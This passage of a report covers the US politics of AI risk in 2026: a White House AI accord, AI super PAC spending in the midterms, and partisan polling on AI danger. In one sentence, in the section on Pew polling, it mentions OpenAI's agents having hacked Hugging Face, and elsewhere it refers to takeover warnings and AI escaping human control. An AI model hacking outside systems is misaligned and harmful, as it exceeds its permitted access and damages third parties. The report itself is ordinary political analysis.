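Other Trump allies attacked Amodei personally. In the week of September 21, a memo by an outside Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. It claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal welfare. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement. The memo also listed abortion and veganism among the movement's faults, without directly tying them to Amodei. He has said that he is not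 a member of the movement. The memo doesn't explain why Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him.

After reading the memo, a conservative who opposes abortion and distrusts animal rights activists could reject Amodei's warning without considering any evidence about AI. Like some Republicans, a Democratic donor with money in an AI company was contemptuous of effective altruists, telling Curi and Caputo that what the movement says about AI safety is "bullshit".

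### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The signers were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman and Amodei had funded opposite sides of the spending fight. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

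The accord asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what people intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the safeguards
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight

Nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its drafters left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

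Fifteen days after Trump called the takeover warnings a hoax, he promoted an accord that calls for companies to make sure their systems don't accidentally hack anyone. The two positions are consistent, because a person can worry about hacking and still think an AI takeover is absurd. Trump also got what he wanted on policy, since the accord contains no new law and no limit on the pace of development. Amodei got outside evaluation, though the accord's summary does not mention the employee-like access he had asked for.

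### Disagreement about the danger itself

By October 2026, Congress had held no vote that required members to take a position on catastrophic AI risk. Eleven bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risk most directly, had not had a hearing. The best evidence of politicians' positions is therefore their statements and the bills they sponsored, which exist for only a minority of them.

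Republican leaders were more worried about losing to China and more eager to override state AI laws, while Democrats were more willing to restrict AI companies. But neither party had a settled position on regulation. Among Republicans, Thune favored guardrails and DeSantis opposed overriding state laws, while Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding them.

The clearest division over AI's danger was between Trump and nearly everyone else. In their statements that week, Johnson, Thune and Vance did not repeat his claim that the warnings were a hoax. Several House Republicans sponsored bills that assumed the danger was real. Some Republicans may have agreed with Trump privately, and others may have stayed quiet because they feared him. Voters hear far more from a president than from the sponsor of a House bill, so Republican voters could have taken a clear cue from Trump even if Republicans in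 Congress had not agreed on a position. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Obernolte hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could reach the floor in December. A recorded vote would show how many Republicans were willing to support a law addressing a danger their president had called a hoax.

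## The November 2026 election and what the spending achieved

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). By then, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Most of that money went into the primaries. The two main networks stayed out of nearly all the contests that decided control of Congress, so the results are a weak test of what AI money can do.

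### A retreat before the vote

The AI groups' biggest spending came before July, although Axios thought that month that it might still be ahead. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Stan, citing Wired, reports that the network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

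Donors were pulling back too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not give again. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

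The lead committee still had $23.82 million on October 14, according to Libnanews, more than twice what the network spent on the general election, so a shortage of money doesn't fully explain the retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI products that nobody asked for. That explanation fits Leading the Future better than Public First, which was on the more popular side of the regulation debate. Yet after the primaries, Public First also mostly stopped supporting candidates directly, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

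Both networks also had reason to hold back because they fund candidates in both parties, and helping one party take the House would have made enemies in the other. UA.News reported that Leading the Future also thought money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI. According to a press article on the website of the advocacy group Encode, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said after the Bores race that the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale.

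### Graham's loss and other close races

South Carolina was the main exception to the retreat. On September 16 Leading the Future announced a $2 million plan to help Republican Senate candidates in states including South Carolina, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. President Trump had handpicked the Republican there, Senator Darline Graham. As her seat began to look vulnerable, Building the Future, the pro-data-center committee with close ties to Leading the Future, joined in. It and American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, spent $4.8 million between them. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Graham won 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

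Other reports give lower figures for the spending on Graham. The Daily Caller News Foundation's figure of over $2 million covers American Mission alone. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a total of nearly $4.1 million, which may leave out late filings.

Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money was useless or that it backfired. Building the Future stepped in because she was already struggling, so its spending would have coincided with a poor result even if the advertisements won her votes. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. The national trend favored Andrews too, since the president's party usually loses midterms and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

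The table lists some candidates the two networks helped who then faced serious general-election contests. Most of the figures come from White and Stan.

| Candidate | Network that helped | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,428 | Lost |
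| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $309,574, in the primary | Won |
| Rhett Marques (R), Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D), Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

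A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the candidate's AI donors did. In these six races, all four Republicans lost and both Democrats won, whichever network had helped them. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn his district to favor Republicans. Six races are too few to prove much, but Fortune's tally of the closest contests, which Stan cites, shows the same pattern. Most Republicans lost whether their AI money came from the side favoring light regulation or the side favoring stricter regulation.

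Public First still gained useful allies. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who also won a House seat, was the architect of California's. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener. The Guardrails Alliance, which also wants tougher rules, spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar amount against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who also lost.

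Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. In Kansas it bought an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit", White reported. Unlike most AI groups' advertisements, this one could lead viewers to associate regulating AI with one political side. But AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Kansas race, too little for many people to have seen it.

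### Adding up the spending

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different groups, races and dates.

| Amount | Who spent it | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least $44 million | The two largest AI groups | House and Senate candidates, through June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs that White tracks | 68 House and Senate seats, through November 3 | White |
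| About $37 million | Leading the Future's network | $27.4 million in primaries and about $10 million in the general election | UA.News and Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's network | The midterms, with no breakdown | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's network | The midterms, by the group's own count | NDTV Profit |

White's $79 million is the total of independent expenditures that the groups reported to the FEC. It includes smaller committees and the two networks but leaves out state races and issue advertising. The $54 million for Leading the Future probably covers more types of spending. For example, the network spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and its nonprofit runs issue campaigns. Public First's total is harder to check because so much of its money passes through a nonprofit.

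According to Libnanews, $47 million of the $52.16 million that Leading the Future's lead committee had paid out by mid-October went to other committees, so the total does not measure its election spending.

White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic total is larger only because of the Bores race, which drew about $27 million and where every serious contender was a Democrat. White's method seems to count attacks on a Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. Without that race, about $23 million helped Democrats, less than the Republican total.

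### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit counted, 41 had won and two races were undecided. Public First supported 17 candidates, and ten won. These totals don't measure the effect of either group's spending.

LPE Project's *The results of the crypto bro elections* reports that 96.6% of incumbents won reelection in 2024. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates, 36 with a similar 97% chance of winning and four with a 50% chance. If its spending has no effect, the committee should still expect about 35 wins from the first group and two from the second, or 92% of its races.

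If the spending did work, and raised each of the four close candidates' chances from 50% to 60%, that would be a large effect. But it would add only 0.4 expected wins and raise the expected win rate from 92% to 93%. Luck alone would typically move the total by more than one win in either direction, so nobody could tell from a committee's record whether its spending had worked.

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% after the election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates Fairshake's races by difficulty. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

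Low win rates are also poor evidence of what spending achieved. Groups affiliated with the Republican strategist Karl Rove spent $175 million in 2012 and lost 21 of 30 races, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Their spokesman said that conservative super PACs had kept the presidential race winnable until the end. He could have been right, since a group that enters only difficult races will lose many of them even if its spending helps, but the results alone can't confirm his claim.

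Sherrod Brown's last two Senate races in Ohio are a somewhat better comparison, because the candidate, the state and the hostile industry were the same. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on the 2024 race, which Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat. They spent $64 million on the 2026 race, and he won. He faced a different opponent the second time, and the national mood probably mattered more than the money in both races.

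The Ohio race also accounts for about $64 million of the $74.7 million that White found crypto and AI groups had put into losing campaigns in competitive races. The Ohio spending was crypto money, so the finding is weak evidence about AI groups.

Even a candidate who wins with a super PAC's help may not act as its donors hope. Leading the Future's advertisements supported Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who benefited most from the network, wants "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Federal guardrails could fit the network's call for a national law, depending on how strict they are. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness,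 which is closer to the network's usual message.

### What experiments on campaigns have found

Experiments in which campaigns contact a random selection of voters are a better guide to what spending achieves than win rates are. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded.

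The experiments did find that campaigning persuaded voters in primaries and on ballot measures. Voters in a general election can rely on the party label, and one more leaflet rarely outweighs it. In a primary the label doesn't help, so voters who know little about the candidates rely more on what campaigns tell them. This supports Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries and suggests that its $10 million in the general election changed few votes.

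However, most of those experiments tested canvassing, phone calls or mail, while super PACs rely heavily on advertising. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). The advertisements had small average effects, which differed little between the primary season and the general election. But most Americans already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is rarely true of first-time House candidates.

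In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018. They compared places with different balances of advertising between the parties, including neighboring counties in different television markets. They found that advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, and that it worked mostly by persuading people rather than by getting more of a party's supporters to vote.

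AI groups therefore had their best chance of changing a result when they paid to introduce a little-known candidate in a primary. Their spending could also have helped in a close House race if the other side didn't match it. It had almost no chance in a safe seat, where even a real gain in votes would not change the winner. None of these studies tested what happens when voters dislike the industry that paid for the advertisement, which was the particular risk for AI groups in 2026.

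### The exit poll on AI and data centers

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. About 65% of those voters chose Democrats. Some politicians and strategists already believed that the issue had helped Democrats win. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, called the results the "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in politics. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centers were certainly a factor.

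They may be right, but the poll could look the same even if AI had not changed a single vote. Suppose that 54 of 100 voters chose the Democrats and 46 chose the Republicans, all for reasons other than AI. Leaving the polls, 36 of the Democratic voters and 20 of the Republican voters agree that AI was a major factor. Democrats would then have won 64% of the 56 voters who called AI a major factor, perhaps because Democratic candidates had talked about it more and their voters were therefore more likely to say it mattered.

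People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did, and a question that names an issue prompts them to call it important. AI had ranked low in the earlier survey that asked about many issues. To find out whether AI changed how people voted, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after the campaign. They could also compare towns facing a proposed data center with towns without one that had voted similarly in the past.

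The poll shows that the issue mattered to more than one party's voters. If 35% of those who called AI and data centers a major factor chose a Republican or someone else, they made up about a fifth of all voters.

The wording is also a problem because it combines AI with data centers. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. These votes are firmer evidence than the exit poll because people voted on data centers directly, with no candidate's party on the ballot line. But a person can oppose a data center because it might raise electricity bills or strain the water supply, and still think AI is overpriced and trivial. Someone else may fear that AI will escape human control and not care where the servers are. A city's construction ban addresses the first person's complaint but may only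 send the developer to another city.

The two concerns can overlap, because fewer data centers would leave less computing power for training advanced models. Some politicians also combined them with other complaints. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia addressed both wealth and AI risk in his victory speech when he said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI could cause human extinction.

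In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. They could have been thinking of lost jobs, harm to children, higher bills or a catastrophe. Neither poll shows how many voters feared a catastrophe, or whether those who did were mostly Democrats.

### Plans for 2028

After the election, Public First Action and its affiliated committees wrote a memo about making AI one of the main issues of 2028, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* ("Anthropic is preparing a political campaign against Big Tech before the US elections"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The groups planned to work on races for president, Congress, governor, state attorney general and state legislatures. For 2027 they wanted federal AI laws that would leave states free to pass their own. They called Leading the Future's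 results a serious failure, but warned that the industry's political campaign was not over and said supporters of regulation should be ready to discredit and defeat it.

Brad Carson of Public First also told Miller and colleagues that AI safety would be a "litmus test" in 2028 for politicians in both parties. AI risk will probably become a party issue if only Democrats apply such a test, but it need not if both parties do. In October, Anthropic announced its own "presidential engagement" effort and said it wanted to reach every serious candidate in both parties (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

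Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organization, wants its party to benefit from the issue. According to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, it spent $6.5 million in the midterms supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, and has since started a research program, with an initial $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said voters had not known which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, but Trump had since given Democrats the lead.

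At the conference where the group presented its plans, the Democratic data analyst David Shor described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation. Flaherty and Shor could both be right for now. But a campaign that presents AI rules as a reason to elect Democrats could weaken bipartisan support for regulation, since experiments have found that Democratic messages can push Republicans toward the opposite position.

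Republicans had their own reasons to reconsider. After the election, Alliance for a Better Future addressed a memo to them. Joynes said that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Ron DeSantis, whom many expect to run for president again, had already distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. If he or another prominent Republican campaigned for AI safeguards in the 2028 primaries, Republican voters would hear conflicting messages from leaders they trust.

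In November, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) presented a rule on outside money in general, Libnanews reported. To take part in the DNC's 2028 primary debates, a candidate must sign a pledge to denounce super PAC and 501(c)(4) nonprofit advertisements that support the candidate or attack a rival for the nomination. Any campaign that has signed can report an advertisement, and the DNC then decides whether the candidate must denounce it or do something more.

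The DNC can't stop a group from advertising, and the rule exempts ads that discuss only policy or oppose Republicans. The AI networks' nonprofits could therefore keep running issue campaigns during the primaries. The rule treats Public First's help for a Democrat the same as Leading the Future's, so a denunciation alone would not show where the party stands on AI.

Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and the Guardrails Alliance said it would oppose candidates the industry supports. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms, according to Stan. The Russian article gives $30 million, but the lower figure fits the committee's October balance better and is still enough for two campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

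It is less certain whether the money still frightens lawmakers. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. His group wants that to be true, and state legislators may still feel more exposed to the spending than members of Congress do.

Leading the Future also needs only 41 senators on its side to block a bill, because AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out the 60-vote requirement after the election and urged anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition.

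## What Democrats and Republicans think of AI risk, 2021 to 2026

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, but that figure doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans agreed. Since 2021, other pollsters have published answers by party to questions about whether AI is dangerous, how fast companies should develop it, who should regulate it, and which parties and companies to trust.

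### Republicans worried first

The longest record is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it. A negative gap means the share was higher among Republicans than Democrats.

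| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) described this as a notable shift. In the next survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Democrats were the more concerned party for the first time. That survey covered 3,488 adults and ran from June 22 to 28, 2026.

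Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among the former and fell by 14 points among the latter, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. People with strong ideological views tend to follow politics closely, so party cues would produce this pattern. But liberals could also have turned against the AI industry because its leaders were working with Trump, without any cue from politicians about AI itself.

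Election money can't explain most of the reversal. The gap moved 20 points between 2023 and 2026, and 14 of those points came before Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The other 6 points are only slightly more than chance could produce, on a rough calculation from the sample sizes. The 2026 survey came before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and before Trump called the takeover warnings a hoax, so neither affected it.

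This question measures how people feel about AI in daily life. Concerned respondents may be thinking of schoolwork or privacy, and many are probably thinking of jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, the share was 68% among Republicans and had risen to 75% among Democrats.

Democrats may have become more pessimistic about jobs because a Republican was president, as partisans often do about the economy when the other party holds the presidency. They may also feel that their own jobs are at greater risk. In a survey from February and March 2026, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

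### Whether AI could destroy humanity

In May 2023, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online. Among 2020 Trump voters, 70% believed that AI threatens humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. Two months later, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI. Three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

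The gap was −10 points in May and about zero in July. The difference probably comes from how the polls worded their questions and grouped people, one by past vote and the other by party, although opinion could have shifted that much in two months.

For a Politico poll, Public First asked 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026, how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. Public First is a London research firm, separate from the network of the same name that supports stricter AI regulation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by 2024 presidential vote.

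| Risk that AI destroys humanity | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant | 20% | 26% | 17% | +9 |
| Moderate | 26% | 29% | 27% | +2 |
| **At least moderate** | **63%** | **72%** | **61%** | **+11** |

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* concluded that there was little difference between Republicans and Democrats. Trump and Harris voters were about equally likely to give the most alarmed answer, but Harris voters were noticeably more likely to call the risk significant. Still, most Trump voters thought AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the warnings were a hoax.

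*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the 63% as people who see a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. Over two-fifths of them chose "moderate", which could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. The timing may also have affected the answers. Interviewing began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump posted about the hoax on the second day. Many respondents would have just heard the warnings, and some would have answered before Trump replied.

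The size of the swing in fear of extinction between 2023 and 2026 is unknown. The figures of −10 for 2023 and +11 for 2026 are 21 points apart, but nobody asked the Reuters question again in 2026, and the people who voted for Trump in 2024 were not all the same people who had voted for him in 2020. Pew Research Center, which used a single question throughout, did find a swing in the same direction.

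### How fast to go

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled Americans from September 24 to 28, 2026, and found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The 22-point gap is much larger than chance would normally produce. For comparison, the margin of error for a party gap in a May poll of 1,117 adults (AP-NORC, 2026) works out at about 8 points.

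Age explains very little of the partisan gap. In the September poll, 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or older said "too fast". If 24% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans were under 30, a 10-point difference between young and old would add about 1 point to the partisan gap.

The parties had looked much closer a few months earlier. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing "too quickly". The Hugging Face hack, Amodei's essay and Trump's attack on the people calling for a slowdown all came between the two polls. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 12 points lower in September, as we would expect if they had taken a cue from Trump.

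The polls differ in other ways that could produce the same result. About 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three answers about pace, while almost everyone in the September poll chose one. YouGov reported independents separately, but AP-NORC usually counts those who lean toward a party as members of it. The polling organizations also recruit respondents differently. YouGov could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking its own question again.

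Surveys agree much more closely on the national totals than on the party figures. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found that about two-thirds of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too fast, while only 2% said too slowly. The national share saying "too fast" seems to have stayed near 65% all year, regardless of shifts within each party.

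Not everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast wants to stop it. In Politico's September poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored pausing development to reduce the risks, while 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue. Goddard quotes Politico's finding that many people who recognize serious risks, especially Trump voters, also want to stay ahead of China. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because some fear what China would do in the meantime.

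Some of the agreement between the parties comes from questions that mention no such tradeoff. About 8 in 10 adults in the September AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. Hardly anyone would oppose that goal, and the answers don't show what either party's voters would give up for it.

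### Who should regulate AI

Voters in both parties want some regulation. In the spring of 2026, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). About three in four wanted it either to impose strict rules or to set broad principles for companies. Combining those two answers can mislead, since Leading the Future could probably support broad principles.

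A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found a similar consensus. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in 10 Republicans preferred that it act independently. An AI treaty would probably face that disagreement even if both parties accepted the danger, as the Kyoto Protocol faced objections about sovereignty.

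Democrats and Republicans also differ widely on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens and found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. This 24-point gap is larger than almost any other in these polls, although majorities of both parties wanted more regulation and one of the center's analysts said that the demand for it "is not a partisan issue".

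Part of the gap was presumably a judgment on Trump, whose administration was the government in question, but part of it is older. A 2023 Fox News poll found that 82% of Biden voters and 70% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI, Gizmodo reported. Yet Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters that spring to see AI as a threat to humanity, so a pollster who asked only about regulation would have concluded that Democrats were more worried.

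The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported a gap of about the same size in Georgia. In an October telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The parties were further apart on building more data centers for AI, which 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed. Opponents mostly gave local and environmental reasons, such as water and electricity use. The poll covers only one state, but it is a reason to doubt Talking Points Memo's claim that data centers hardly divide the parties.

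Voters have no settled view on preemption, the issue that matters most to the super PACs, and each side can cite a poll question that supports it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. But in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, voters choosing who should oversee AI divided almost evenly among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and few chose the president.

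### Which party, government or company to trust

Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of the government's ability to regulate AI under Biden, but Democrats became the more skeptical party after the presidency changed hands. The table compares two surveys from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), one from the last year of Biden's term and one from February 2026.

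| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The first gap moved by 29 points in about two years, the largest shift in any gap that a pollster measured repeatedly with the same question. Democrats still believed in regulation. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Trust in a regulator seems to depend largely on who runs it, so the gap could reverse again under a Democratic president.

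The company figures need a different explanation, because control of the companies did not change. The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly survey of the reputations of well-known companies, shows a similar shift. Republicans scored OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also wrote that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, a far stronger claim than a 12-point difference supports.

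Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok moved in the same direction as OpenAI, so a shared cause, such as their leaders' relations with the Trump administration, is a more likely explanation than the donations OpenAI's president made to one super PAC.

Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. The survey first included the company in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The small gap is surprising because Sacks had been calling Anthropic an ally of the Democrats since October 2025, and early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Perhaps few people had followed the quarrel, or Republicans who disliked the company's politics liked its products.

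Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, Pointer reported. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was the better one on AI. The poll showed no sign of a Democratic lead on the issue five weeks before the election, even though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. After the election, however, Rob Flaherty of Tomorrow Together said Trump had given Democrats the lead.

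Which party people prefer on AI depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In an April poll (Fox News, 2026), 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, so almost everyone picked a party. Only 13% of Republicans chose the Democrats. The AP-NORC question let people say they trusted neither party, and 3 in 10 people in each party did. Leaving out that option pushes uncertain people to pick their own party and makes an issue look more partisan than it is.

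### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The table lists the 2026 questions that have results by party or presidential vote. Rows marked with an asterisk compare Harris and Trump voters.

| Question | Month | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Is the danger real?** | | | | | |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | June | 75% | 68% | +7 | Pew Research Center |
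| At least a moderate risk to humanity* | September | 72% | 61% | +11 | The Blaze |
| **How fast should it go?** | | | | | |
| Advancing too quickly | May–June | 71% | 66% | +5 | YouGov |
| Pause development* | September | 58% | 44% | +14 | The Blaze |
| Developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | +22 | Pointer |
| **Who should regulate it?** | | | | | |
| Protect the public before innovation | May | 83% | 77% | +6 | Balara |
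| Coordinate with other countries | May | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 | Balara |
| Government has done too little | February–March | 77% | 53% | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| **Whom do you trust?** | | | | | |
| Little confidence in AI companies | February | 65% | 53% | +12 | Pew Research Center |
| Little confidence in government | February | 74% | 61% | +13 | Pew Research Center |
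| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | February–March | 73% | 8% | +65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

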